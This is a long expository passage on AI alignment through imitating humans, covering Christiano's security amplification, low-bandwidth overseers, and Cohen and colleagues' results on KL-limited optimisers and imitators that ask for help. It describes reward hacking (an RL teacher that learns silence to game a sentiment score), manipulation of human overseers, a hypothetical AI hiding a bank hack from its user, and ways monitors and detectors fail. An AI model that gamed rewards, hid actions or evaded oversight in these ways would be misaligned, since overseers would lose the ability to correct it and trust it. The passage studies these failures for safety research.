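Reinikainen's Finnish-language article *Kripkenstein semanttista realismia vastaan* divides Kripke's puzzle into problems of normativity, error and infinity. The problem of error is that people are disposed to make mistakes, so their dispositions can't simply be read as the rule they mean to follow. This is mostly not a problem for an imitator, because it is meant to copy people's mistakes too. The problem of infinity still applies to an imitator, and Reinikainen considers that problem unsolved.

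### A person with more memory and time

Kripke considers two ways to understand the claim that the person would give the right sum if they had enough memory and lived long enough, and he finds that neither solves the problem.

We could describe the enlarged person physically, as someone with extra brain tissue who lives for many centuries, but nobody knows what such a person would do. They might add correctly, go mad, or start to answer according to quus. We could instead stipulate that they have whatever they need to carry out their intention to add. They would then certainly give the sum, but only because we had already assumed that they mean plus, which is what the sceptic asked about.

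Defenders of dispositions reply that scientists idealise all the time. No real surface is free of friction, yet physicists can say that a puck on a frictionless surface would keep sliding, because pucks slide further on smoother ice, as the law predicts. Similarly, people can do longer sums with more paper and time. It seems reasonable to extend that trend, even if nobody can say what would happen to a real brain after 500 years.

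The reply is quite good for addition, where more time and paper bring people closer to one answer. That answer is correct regardless of anyone's behaviour, so we can check whether people are approaching it. The reply is less convincing for a billion-page document that ends with the question of whether the reader approves of the plan it describes. Someone who thinks about a difficult plan for an hour, a week and a year may change their mind each time, and two people may drift further apart. With no answer for them to converge on, the result depends on how much time the designer gives them. We also don't need the enlarged person for sums, since a computer can add the two numbers, whereas the answer about the plan was supposed to come from that person.

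Another reply compares the person to a glass packed in foam, which is still fragile even though the foam would keep it from breaking. People may likewise be disposed to add numbers of any size, with their short lives and small memories getting in the way. Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, argue that this reply fails because at least some of these limits are a fairly permanent part of the person. Unlike unpacking a glass, removing the limits of a human brain would leave a different kind of creature.

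### Building a long sum from short steps

In a 2020 article in the philosophy journal *Noûs*, Jared Warren avoids the enlarged person by building the large answer from small steps that ordinary people are disposed to take. In column addition, each step involves two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases. Anyone who has learned to add can handle all 200. Chaining these responses from right to left gives the sum of two numbers of any length.

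This reply is the most useful one for developers because they can test it. Twenty people could work through all 200 cases in an afternoon. It also makes quus harder to defend. The person would have to respond differently at some column, but someone who sees only two digits and a carry can't tell which column they are working on.

But somebody has to choose how to join the steps. The 200 responses don't include an instruction to carry on until the digits run out, so a sceptic could propose stopping after two billion columns and writing 5. Warren can answer that people are also disposed to move on to the next column. That is true of the columns they actually reach, but asking whether it is true of the two-billionth raises the original question again.

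Mistakes are a further problem specific to imitation. Suppose a careful person gets one column in 10,000 wrong. Over two billion columns they would make about 200,000 mistakes, and the chance of a correct total would be around e^−200,000. Faithfully imitating each human step would therefore almost certainly produce a wrong answer. A philosopher of meaning can set the mistakes aside by considering only steps taken under good conditions. A designer who does the same gets the right sum, but is then imitating a nonexistent person who never makes mistakes.

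It isn't even clear what the small steps are for the billion-page document. Two readers may each find their own thousand pages harmless, while a clause in one batch combines with a clause in the other to make the plan a disaster. Proposals to split hard questions among many copies of a person have to deal with this problem.

### "Any conceivable human"

*Conditioning Predictive Models* treats the enlarged person as something to predict, since a prompt can imply that such a person exists. Hubinger and colleagues hope to obtain the results of long research projects this way, by asking for writing from a world where, say, a disaster had delayed AI and given safety researchers decades to work. They think careful prompting might safely elicit anything that "any conceivable human or group of humans" could do, but nothing beyond that.

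They stop there because a predictor's output depends on who is likely to have written the text. Suppose it assigns a probability of 10⁻⁶ to people having written an astonishing piece of work, and 10⁻⁴ to an AI having written it. Given that the work exists, the odds are 100 to 1 that an AI is the author, so the predictor will mostly output what it predicts that AI would write. If the predicted AI is hostile, the output may be dangerous even though the predictor is only predicting.

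This makes the limit somewhat precise, but it sets the limit at the point where the predictor begins to find an AI author more likely than a human one, not where human ability ends. That point moves if the predictor comes to think that capable AIs are common, and the developers may not know where it is. An enormous input also affects the guess about authorship, because people seldom write billion-page documents or reply to them. A sensible predictor would expect that a machine had produced the document and that another machine would read it.

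As a description of people, "any conceivable human" is indefinite. A million people reading a page a minute could read a billion pages in about 17 hours, at a thousand pages each, though none of them would have read the whole. A single reader who remembers a billion pages is conceivable in the sense that one can tell a coherent story about her, but not if the phrase means someone with a human brain.

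The stricter meaning keeps a real limit on ability, but nobody can take in the whole document, so there is still no target for it as a whole. Under the looser meaning there may be a target, but the limit rises to whatever this reader could do. That could matter a great deal for safety, because someone who could keep every chemistry paper ever published in mind at once might see how to make a weapon that no actual chemist has thought of. We also have no evidence about what such a reader would want after some 1,900 years of reading, so the observation that people mostly have ordinary wishes gives little reassurance.

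To give every input a target, the designer would have to let the person's memory and time grow with the input, without any fixed limit. But a person with unlimited paper and time can carry out any computer program by hand, including whatever program a dangerous AI would run. If "what a person could do" includes that, the ability ceiling excludes nothing a computer could do.

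## Limiting questions to those a person can safely be asked

Imagining a person with enough capacity to handle every input removes the limits that were supposed to make imitation safe. One could instead reduce the input until an ordinary person can handle it, as Christiano proposed in a method called security amplification. It requires people to behave well only on questions simple enough to be safe, and tries to answer all other questions using those.

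He imagines a person who answers questions over a text channel and normally cooperates, which means being honest, volunteering useful information and following instructions. An attack is a sequence of messages that makes the person stop cooperating. It might be a threat, or a clever argument for sabotaging the work. One deliberately odd example is the phrase "not playing solitaire", which for some reason makes this person's judgement collapse. An attack that works on a person should also work on a good imitator of that person, as with the steering in the computer games.

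Extra copies of the person don't protect against a harmful argument, because an argument that convinces one copy will convince them all. Having ten copies vote on every decision would help if they failed independently. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per day of trying to wreck the project, most of them would almost never do so on the same day. To prevent a shared failure, Christiano wants to arrange the work so that no copy ever reads the whole argument.

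### Reading a sentence in pieces

In the discussion under Wei Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Christiano sketched how a group of copies could do this, using Dai's example of a twenty-word sentence about undisciplined children who couldn't sit still. "Corrigibility" is roughly the cooperative behaviour just described.

Imagine that the copies pass each other sealed envelopes. One copy receives the question "What does the sentence in this envelope mean?" Without opening the envelope, it has the sentence cut in two at each of the 19 gaps between its words and asks other copies what each part could mean. Those copies do the same with their parts, until someone opens an envelope that contains a single word. The possible meanings come back in further envelopes, and other copies judge which of them fit together. For example, a copy might have to say, without seeing the sentence,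 whether a noun phrase that refers to [envelope] makes sense with a verb phrase that implies [envelope].

This is extremely slow. If the copies start afresh each time, a phrase of n words leads to 3ⁿ⁻¹ questions about meaning, or about 1.2 billion for twenty words. Storing the answers would help a lot, since a twenty-word sentence contains only 210 different phrases. Christiano accepts this slowness because developers would train a neural network to give the group's answers directly. Copies of that network would then form the next group, and could safely handle somewhat larger pieces. He hopes that each round makes the simplest successful attack more complex, until nobody could find one.

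### A measure of complexity

The method only works if the pieces really are simpler than the original question. To measure this, Christiano imagines a well-meaning person who picks questions at random. If µ(Q) is the probability that they pick question Q, its complexity is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With base-2 logarithms, complexity is measured in bits, and each extra bit halves the probability. An attacker would have to look through about a million random questions to find one with a complexity of 20 bits.

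Christiano suggests that, to pick a question, the person might type a random string 5% of the time, ask about an event in their life 2% of the time, flip coins to work through a hierarchy of topics 15% of the time, and do something else 80% of the time. These figures add up to 102%, so they are clearly only illustrations. He also supposes that, half of the time, the person picks another question and then takes one of the sub-questions that come up in answering it.

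This last habit is what makes sub-questions simpler. "When did [envelope] happen?" could come up in asking whether some event helped cause the Great Depression, or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. Let Q₁, Q₂ and so on be all the questions that lead to a sub-question Q′, and suppose that every question has N sub-questions. Then

µ(Q′) ≥ [µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …] / 2N,

where the 2 comes from picking a sub-question only half of the time, and the N from having to land on this one. So Q′ is simpler than the question it came from if that question accounts for less than 1/(2N) of the sum in brackets.

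With 16 sub-questions per question, the fraction is 1/32. Since 32 = 2⁵, each sub-question must leave out about 5 bits of information about the original question, so that someone who sees the sub-question should have less than one chance in 32 of guessing the original. If 320 equally likely questions lead to the same sub-question, it is at least ten times as probable as any of them, and therefore at least 3.3 bits simpler. A sub-question that repeats nearly the whole original makes the original easy to guess, so this argument doesn't show that the sub-question is simpler.

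Christiano wrote that this could not be the right definition and that he expected a better one to turn up. One difficulty is that nobody can calculate µ for a real question, because it depends on everything a well-meaning person might think to ask.

### How many questions are safe

The group eventually reaches questions it can't split any further. The hope is that these are simpler than the simplest attack on one person.

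Christiano suggested testing this by brute force. A tester who makes up a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, so 10⁸ questions would take one person 500 years. He guessed that testers looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random picking does. In that case, matching 10⁸ random questions would take one person between six months and 50 years, which a small team could manage.

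He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ questions (about 27 bits) would contain no attack, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰ (about 100 bits). He wasn't sure where in between the attacks would begin. Both figures are guesses about a thoughtful AI researcher or futurist briefed on all the known dangers. An ordinary person might be easier to attack.

A clean test also wouldn't rule out an attack. If an attack has a probability of 10⁻⁸, a test of 10⁸ random questions will miss it about 37% of the time. Testers could avoid this by checking every question with a probability of at least 10⁻⁸. There are at most 10⁸ of these, because probabilities can't add up to more than one, but testers would need to know µ to list them.

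### Gibberish and persuasive arguments

A random string counts as complex even though the imaginary person types one 5% of the time, because all random strings share that 5%. Suppose they are all 20 tokens long and use a vocabulary of 50,000. Each string then has a probability of 0.05 / 50,000²⁰, so its complexity is about 317 bits. By the same calculation, one random token has a complexity of about 20 bits, and two have about 36. With a limit of 27 bits, a copy could look at one token of such a string, but not at two together.

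So no copy would read the whole of one of Cherepanova and Zou's nonsense strings, and nobody would need to decide what a person would say to it. The copies would look at the tokens separately, try to combine them into something meaningful, and presumably report that they couldn't. However, those strings exploit flaws in trained networks, and Christiano says that security amplification removes only the weaknesses that come from the person. The network trained on the group's answers may read longer pieces of text, and it could have flaws of its own.

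An attack in plain English can be much shorter than a random string of the same complexity. At about one bit per character, "I know where you live" would come to only 21 bits, but its complexity under the measure is higher because a well-meaning person would rarely send it. The message may or may not frighten a copy that knows nothing else about the conversation.

Longer arguments have to be split up. A copy asks whether [envelope] follows from [envelope] and [envelope], and other copies examine the parts, instead of one copy reading the argument and finding it convincing. This might have protected Maria, the charity treasurer, because whether the appeal was really urgent would have been a separate question. Christiano thinks people can often spot a bad argument once they see, step by step, how it convinced them. He could not rule out an argument that stays convincing however many times the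 group examines its own reasoning, but he wasn't sure such an argument should count as an attack.

### A translator who never sees a sentence

Splitting questions up also destroys abilities. Someone fluent in French can translate a sentence by reading it but may not be able to explain how, so they can't pass the skill on in small steps. Dai suggested this example, and Christiano accepts that translations get worse if no translator sees a whole sentence. He also accepts that after enough rounds the group may know no French and be able to suggest only that someone consult a dictionary. In effect, the method replaces the person with what he calls an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion most common questions.

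Enough of these impoverished overseers, working together, could carry out any computer program by hand, but that includes dangerous programs. Christiano therefore needs a set of simple questions and answers that lets the group become as capable as necessary while staying cooperative, which he calls a "core" for reasoning. The group might not know French, but it could learn to use outside sources safely, including human translators.

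Nobody has found such a core. Christiano thought that if the overall approach worked, there was about an even chance that it would use a core we understand rather than a messy one learned from people. In a later essay, *Towards formalizing universality*, he asks whether there are kinds of reasoning that work but that people fundamentally can't understand. He also tries to define the property the group needs, which is roughly to be better informed than any particular simpler computation. To meet that standard, a group that runs a program by hand must also have whatever knowledge is contained in the program's computation.

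Questions that are harmless on their own can also produce a harmful plan together. Suppose one copy asks what the user wants, and another asks which behaviour is best according to those values. Together, these questions can lead the group to single-mindedly pursue a mistaken guess about what the user wants. In the discussion under Dai's post, Christiano recommended asking "what should I do?" given the best guess about the user's values, because the answer can then include checking with the user. So even if every copy behaves well, the group's safety depends on someone knowing which questions to avoid.

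### Replacing the person with a table

Many readers had pictured each copy as someone with between 15 minutes and a day to study a problem. William Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, pointed out that the secure version requires a "low bandwidth overseer", who sees the world through a very narrow channel. He worked out roughly how much could pass through it:

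| Kind of input | With 10⁸ possible inputs | With 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |
| Random lower-case letters | 5 | 20 |
| Words chosen freely from a list of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Words of typical English | 10 | 38 |

The figures for typical English look too high, since they imply less than three bits per word. At one bit per character, the channel would hold about 4 words at the lower limit and 17 at the upper limit.

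Saunders also noticed that if the set of possible inputs is fixed, developers could show the person every input, record the answers, and then use the resulting table in the person's place. Anyone who doubts that a huge number of lookups in such a table could accomplish a given task should also doubt that a group of narrow-channel overseers could.

The table suits imitation because every question in it is small enough for a person to take in and has a recorded human answer, given under known response conditions. An imitator of the narrow-channel overseer could therefore meet the input-by-input ceiling, and developers could check this one entry at a time. The ceiling would not extend to the group, because its answer to a long question would come from perhaps billions of lookups and would not match any person's response.

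Saunders concludes that people would have to work out explicitly how to reason, and the system would learn that instead of learning to reason from people. He gives an example from Christiano, who had played three rounds of a game in which two debaters argue about what a picture shows. One says it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then defends this by saying that two lines meet at about 60 degrees, and so on. If they end up disagreeing about a single pixel, the judge is allowed to look at that pixel. Christiano believed that the honest debater could win quite easily, which suggested to him that a group could recognise pictures in the same way. Nobody looks at a cat like this, and the example made Saunders more nervous about whether the method would work.

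### Losing the ability to help

Dai thinks cooperation may be like translation. To be helpful, people guess what someone means, picture that person's situation, and weigh the request against what the person would mind, mostly without being able to explain how. A copy that sees only a fragment of the request can't use most of this knowledge. He expects the group to read requests too literally and often to miss that they are ambiguous.

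The sentence about the children somewhat supports him. Dai had picked it because it was subtly ambiguous, and Christiano doubted that his procedure would find the second reading without searching a very large database for similar phrases. The group could try to learn about meaning and helpfulness from people outside it, but Dai sees the same problem there, because showing those people large pieces of text risks manipulating them, and showing them only small pieces loses much of what they know.

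Christiano's main answer was that a mistake is different from a betrayal. Dai had imagined an AI that is asked to make money and hacks into a bank, not knowing that its user would object. Christiano considered this a failure of ability that a reasonably able system would avoid. He thought the method had to prevent a different case, in which the AI hides the hack because it knows that the user would stop it. He agreed that a small core could not reliably detect ambiguities, but hoped that it could avoid betrayal from the start and get better at understanding people as the group grew. He called Dai's post a "reasonable but not decisive" objection. His distinction seems fair, but it narrows what the method is supposed to prevent, since a well-meaning system that misunderstands its users can do serious harm.

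Dai also asked why the method needs people at all. If they follow precise instructions on tiny inputs, they are working as "human transistors", and developers could write the program themselves. Christiano replied that people are more flexible than hand-written rules even when they see very little. More importantly, he thought, training a network on the group's answers can turn an impractically slow procedure into a fast one. Dai pointed out that this speedup doesn't require people. If a hand-written program would do as well, the finished system's safety comes from the procedure rather than from its resemblance to a person.

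Splitting a task into small steps can also make it harder to learn. A network can learn to translate from pairs of sentences, but a group that translates in small steps also needs a lot of linguistics, which may be harder to learn. The explicit way to predict a property of a molecule uses quantum mechanics, whereas a network might find a shortcut. Christiano accepted that the parts of a task must not be much harder to learn than the task itself. If the only workable shortcut is one nobody understands, developers will need a separate argument that it is safe.

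It is also unclear how the group would learn from its mistakes. If a customer returns a bad translation, any of a vast number of small answers may have caused the error. Saunders suggested tracing the error back through the group step by step. Christiano preferred adding the failure to a store of experience that the group consults later, though he wasn't sure exactly how this should work.

### Evidence so far

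Christiano tried splitting up tasks this way in a programming project for part of a summer. He became more optimistic about the idea but ambivalent about its practical use. He later added a note to his proposal saying that the splitting procedure can't work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

In 2018, the research organisation Ought was planning experiments on whether people can solve hard problems by dividing them up. A commenter on Dai's post proposed a test closer to the security question, in which a malicious expert would give deceptive advice and a group whose members lacked all context would have to spot it. The reply was that nobody planned to run it. There seems to be no published experiment since then that compares attacks on a person with attacks on such a group, and no published search through 10⁸ questions.

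Language models could now play the copies, which would make such experiments much cheaper. The experiments could show whether splitting up a message makes an attack harder, but not how many questions a person can safely be asked, because models and people have different weaknesses.

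## Imitators that ask for help in unprecedented situations

Christiano's method keeps difficult inputs away from people. Another approach is to let an imitator receive any input and ask a person for help whenever it can't predict what that person would do. Michael Cohen, who also defends the human-level ceiling, developed this idea with several co-authors, partly in response to a weakness they found in an otherwise ideal imitator.

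*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen et al., 2024) describes an imitator whose hypotheses about a person are all the computer programs that could predict that person's actions. Each hypothesis starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is its length in bits, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. Whenever the person acts, the imitator multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that action, then rescales the weights to sum to one. It predicts the next action by taking the weighted average of all the hypotheses' predictions.

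### Hypotheses that agree until something new happens

For any hypothesis H about the person and any event E that has never happened, such as the arrival of an input longer than a million words, there is a second program that follows H until E happens and then follows some simple, inhuman policy (a rule for choosing actions). Both programs make the same predictions until E happens, so no amount of data from before E can favour one over the other. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the switching program starts with 2⁻²⁰ of H's weight, or about a millionth. It still has that fraction of H's weight when E happens, however long the imitator has watched the person. The same is true for every other hypothesis, so the switching versions together hold about a millionth of the total weight.

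The first page of gibberish, the first billion-page document and the first superhumanly persuasive message could all be unprecedented events. As data accumulates, fewer simple events remain unprecedented, but this happens very slowly. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest thing that happened to you for the first time last month with the simplest thing that happened to you for the first time in your second month of life. They prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses the fact that every time step is a new event, and some very late steps, such as step 10¹², take only a few symbols to describe.

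### The theorem in bits

This small weight matters most when developers build a second system, the optimiser, on top of the imitator. They commonly train a language model to imitate text and then use reinforcement learning to make it earn a reward, with a limit or penalty on its KL divergence from the imitator. This constraint is supposed to keep the optimiser close to human behaviour.

Theorem 1 in the paper concerns what such a limit still allows. Let U be the optimiser's goal, a formula that scores whole histories from 0 to 1, and let K(·) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. Suppose E has just happened for the first time. Then for any score v below the best expected score available, there is a policy π that expects to score more than v and satisfies

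KL(π ‖ imitator) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ) bits.

Here ξ is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a small constant for the code that searches through possible policies. The last term is there because the search must determine when to stop. Cohen and colleagues say it is harder to interpret than the others, though one can choose v to make the product simple. For a goal that just adds up rewards, K(U) is very small.

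Let Δ be the right-hand side of the bound. The switching hypotheses that follow π after E hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight, so the imitator gives every course of action at least 2^−Δ times the probability that π gives it. The logarithm of π's probability divided by the imitator's is therefore at most Δ bits for every course of action. The KL divergence is an average of these logarithms, so it is also at most Δ bits.

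One bit is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, so a bound of 20 bits equals 13.9 nats. The 2024 version of the paper divides by log 2 where it should multiply. If the logarithm is natural, its formula gives 28.9 nats, which is still a valid bound but about twice as large as the one the proof supports.

### How an optimiser uses a millionth of the weight

An imitator that simply samples its actions would follow the inhuman policy after E in only about one run in a million. But someone who generated a million runs and kept the one with the highest score would have about a 63% chance of finding that policy. Reinforcement learning can find it with far fewer runs.

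The divergence from switching to an inhuman policy is also bounded, however long the policy continues. Suppose the policy is to press the same key at every step, and the ordinary hypotheses give that key a probability of one half each time. The first several presses each add about one bit of divergence, but each press also halves the weight of the ordinary hypotheses relative to the switching ones. After 20 presses the two have equal weight, and after 40 the imitator is almost certain that the same key will be pressed next. The total divergence never exceeds 20 bits. The optimiser can also copy the imitator until E happens, which adds no divergence, and save its whole allowance for that moment.

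An optimiser can stay close to an imitator and still be far from the person being imitated. Suppose the person never takes some action, the imitator takes it one time in a thousand, and the optimiser copies the imitator exactly. The divergence from the person to the imitator is 0.001 nats and the divergence from the optimiser to the imitator is zero, but the divergence from the optimiser to the person is infinite.

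Total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two policies give to any event, can be a worse measure of closeness than KL divergence. A limit of 1% on this gap would let the optimiser do something wholly inhuman 1% of the time, even if the imitator were perfect. A limit on KL divergence at least rules out anything to which the imitator gives zero probability, but that is almost nothing if the imitator gives some weight to every program.

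The theorem shows that a high-scoring policy exists within the limit, but not that training would find it or that it would do harm. For the claim of harm, Cohen and colleagues rely on earlier arguments that a very capable system could get the most reward by taking control of whatever supplies it. Their imitator is also an idealisation that no computer could run. They cite the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's view that neural networks generalise well because they approximate the same preference for short programs. But they accept that results of this kind may not carry over in practice, so they also ran an experiment.

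### A teacher who says nothing

The experiment used a version of Mixtral, an open language model from Mistral, that had only learned to predict text. Mixtral wrote the student's side of a conversation, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's side. A small program rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens. The agent's total divergence from Mixtral over the conversation was limited to either 10 or 20 nats.

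With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the program rated an empty reply as neutral, which earned 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, so more replies fitted into the conversation. It used much of its budget on the first few silences, after which Mixtral itself predicted more. A budget of 10 nats wasn't enough for the agent to change the spacing or ensure that the student stayed silent, but it still used most of that budget to move the conversation toward silence.

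The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the teacher with the larger budget, treating plain Mixtral as having a budget of zero. The margins of error are about 2 to 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Larger budget "better" | Larger budget "more complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats and plain Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
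| 20 nats and plain Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats and 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

A limit of 10 nats comes to only 0.04 nats per token, but it is enough to turn something with a probability of one in 22,000 into a certainty (e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026). Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 teachers in the training data would keep answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent's behavior was further from that of the teachers in the data than from Mixtral's, though they didn't measure this. When they retrained the agents on conversations twice as long with the same total budget, silence was about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. They advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

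The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an optimiser can redirect an imitator towards a simple behaviour that people rarely show, with only a small KL divergence from the imitator. But no unprecedented event triggered the change, and silence was a simple policy for reasons unrelated to its high reward. The researchers also discarded one of the four agents with a budget of 10 nats because it had learned to get much less reward than the others. This 2024 result from one model is weak evidence about how the much stronger models of 2026 would behave.

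An online reader of Cohen and colleagues' paper suggested applying the KL penalty at several scales, so that a conversation would have to look normal in summary as well as token by token. This might catch the silent teacher, because "The teacher said nothing for the whole lesson" is an odd summary. The reader noted that someone would need to test whether odd behaviour reliably produces improbable summaries.

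### Acting only where the hypotheses agree

Cohen and colleagues had already described a more cautious imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It ranks its hypotheses by weight and counts a hypothesis as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability any plausible hypothesis gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person to choose the action.

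Suppose there are two hypotheses about what a clerk would do with an odd invoice. One gives a 90% chance of holding it and a 10% chance of paying it, while the other gives 60% and 40%. The imitator uses the lower probability for each action, so it holds the invoice with probability 60%, pays it with probability 10%, and asks the clerk with the remaining 30%. If a third plausible hypothesis gives a 100% chance of deleting the accounts, the lowest probability for every action is zero and the imitator always asks. A switching hypothesis on the list can therefore make the imitator ask for help but can't make it act.

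The safety guarantee requires the true hypothesis about the person to stay on the list. If that hypothesis starts with weight w, the probability that it always stays there is at least 1 − α/w. If w is one in a million and α is one in 100 million, that probability is at least 99%.

Let p be the probability that the person would take some action, and θ the probability that the imitator asks for help. If the true hypothesis is on the list, the imitator takes the action without asking with probability at most p. Asking the person adds another θp, so the total is at most (1 + θ)p. An action that the person would never take therefore has probability zero. If θ never exceeds 1% over 100 steps, no outcome becomes more than 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 times as likely as it would be if the person acted throughout. The paper's own theorem also covers imitators that ask much more often, but its bound is far weaker.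 Once an event is unlikely enough, squaring its probability reduces that bound only about eightfold.

An imitator that always asked for help would be safe but useless, so the paper also limits how often it asks. If you cube the probability of asking at each step and add up the cubes over an infinite run, the expected total is finite. This rules out asking 1% of the time forever, but it allows a probability that shrinks over time, such as 1/√t at step t. That imitator would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps and would never stop asking completely.

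The finite total can be enormous, because the bound is

|A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of possible actions. The paper includes a toy example in which the imitator learns how a travel agent picks restaurants for three fussy clients. It has about half a million hypotheses, 17 possible actions and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. If all the hypotheses start with equal weight, the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The whole run lasted only 32,768 steps, so the bound says nothing about it. In practice the imitator asked about 487 times per run, or in roughly 4% of the cases where a client needed a restaurant, and no client left in any of 20 runs. The true hypothesis was on the list from the start, though. A real person's behaviour will never exactly match any of a program's hypotheses, and the paper leaves that case to later work.

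The cautious imitator would also fix the problem with the optimiser. Because the imitator never overstates the probability that the person would take an action, an optimiser within b nats of the imitator is also within b nats of the person. But when the plausible hypotheses disagree completely, no policy is within any finite distance of the imitator, so the optimiser has to stop and ask for help too.

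Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a realistic set of hypotheses. Developers could train several networks and have the system ask for help when they disagree, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant hypotheses. One reason to hesitate is that the noisy strings in Duan and colleagues' gibberish experiments worked on several different models. Networks trained on similar text may agree about an input that no person could read, and then the system wouldn't ask for help.

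### What the person can answer

The mathematical model represents the person as a function that assigns a probability to every action after every possible history. If a history is gibberish, the imitator can get the missing response by asking the person, as long as the person is free to type "I cannot read this".

Asking doesn't help with inputs that are too large, since the person can still respond to only a fragment. Responding to a fragment may be safe enough if nothing urgent depends on the rest of the input.

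This limit can apply even to ordinary inputs, because a history includes everything that has happened since the imitator started. After the imitator had worked at machine speed for a year, nobody could read the whole history before answering. One could define the person's policy as whatever they do after reading only the last page, which would meet the mathematical requirements. But the guarantee would then compare the imitator with someone who might approve a payment that they would have refused after reading the previous hundred pages.

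Asking the person for help can make things worse when a message is manipulative. A message more persuasive than anything in the record should make the imitator ask, so the person will see it. If Maria, the charity treasurer, reads the appeal and sends the £40,000, the guarantee still holds, because it only compares the imitator with her. The imitator also learns from her answer and may handle the next such appeal without asking. An attacker who knows the rule could make a message strange to ensure that a person reads it. Restricting the questions in advance would protect Maria from this, but the imitator would lose some of its abilities.

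People may also answer badly in situations they would never have got into themselves. An imitator's small steering errors could put a car into a skid that its driver would have avoided. If the imitator then hands control to the driver, the driver has perhaps a second to react, and the imitator records the panicked response as the right one for skids.

The theorem about unlikely events also assumes that people behave the same whether or not they chose the earlier actions. But someone who has driven for three hours is usually paying attention to the road, and may respond differently from someone who has been reading a magazine because the car asked for help only twice in that time.

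### Later work on asking for help

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that starts with no knowledge and can't undo its mistakes. In the paper's example, one of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and an agent working alone can't tell which is which without trying one. The agent in the paper can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation.

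The agent asks its mentor for help when a situation is too unlike those it has seen before. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's average shortfall relative to the mentor, and the share of steps on which it asks, both shrink to zero over time. But the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of dimensions along which situations can differ increases. With n dimensions, the total shortfall over T steps grows at most roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With ten dimensions, halving the guaranteed average shortfall takes about four million (2²²) times as many steps.

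The result also depends on a measure of similarity under which similar situations call for similar actions. Counting changed words would work well enough for random gibberish but badly for instructions, because "pay the invoice" and "do not pay the invoice" differ by only two words.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses the switching hypotheses as a safety mechanism. Its agent seeks reward instead of imitating anyone. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's hypotheses allow rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, the agent expects them to continue as long as nothing changes. When something new happens, it can't rule out a hypothesis in which every later reward is −L. If that hypothesis has a weight of 2⁻²⁰ and L is about 2.1 million, the agent's expected reward falls from nearly 1 to −1, and a mentor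 takes over.

For large enough L, the agent's own choices never cause a given simple event before a mentor has caused it. The agent learns to do at least about as well as its best mentor on almost all steps. To learn from the mentors, it also starts following one at random times. The chance that it starts falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step one million.

The mentors don't have to recognise every catastrophe, but when they take over they must never cause the bad event themselves, even in situations the agent's earlier actions created. The result therefore still needs people who respond well to strange situations. The agent also avoids new events whether they are good or bad, and it might build a successor without the same restraint. As with the cautious imitator, a computer couldn't run it exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments.

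### Saying "I don't know"

An imitator could also decline to answer without passing the input to anyone. Adam Gleave proposed something like this while discussing his team's work on Go. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple strategy that consistently beats programs far stronger than any human player. Gleave worried that similar weaknesses would affect training schemes in which a helper AI replaces a human judge and rewards a main AI. The main AI might learn to fool the helper instead of doing the task.

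He suggested that the helper might imitate the judge on most inputs and say "I don't know" on adversarial ones. Developers could then use another method, such as splitting up the question, on the inputs it declined. Gleave thought this might be much easier than making the helper resist every attack, which he suspected was impossible. But he also thought detecting adversarial inputs was still far from solved.

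Detection is hard partly because an attacker can search for inputs that fool both the helper and the detector. Also, if one input in a million is an attack and the detector wrongly flags 1% of ordinary inputs, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms for every attack. Answering "I don't know" to a faintly altered photograph of a panda is safer than answering "gibbon", but it is still poor imitation, because a person would say "panda" without hesitation.

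Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, disagreed with Gleave about how much the weakness matters. He thought this kind of training already tolerates faults well. When the main AI finds a way to fool the helper, people label the new examples and the helper learns to resist them, so the main drawback is that developers need more human labels. Gleave mostly accepted this for the standard method, in which people keep correcting the helper. At worst, he thought, the main AI would move from one trick to the next, which would make it useless but probably not very dangerous. He still worried that the number of labels needed could grow exponentially, and he pointed out that the corrections stop when inputs become too complex for people to judge. Greenblatt expected a similar argument to apply to methods designed for such inputs, including debate between AIs.
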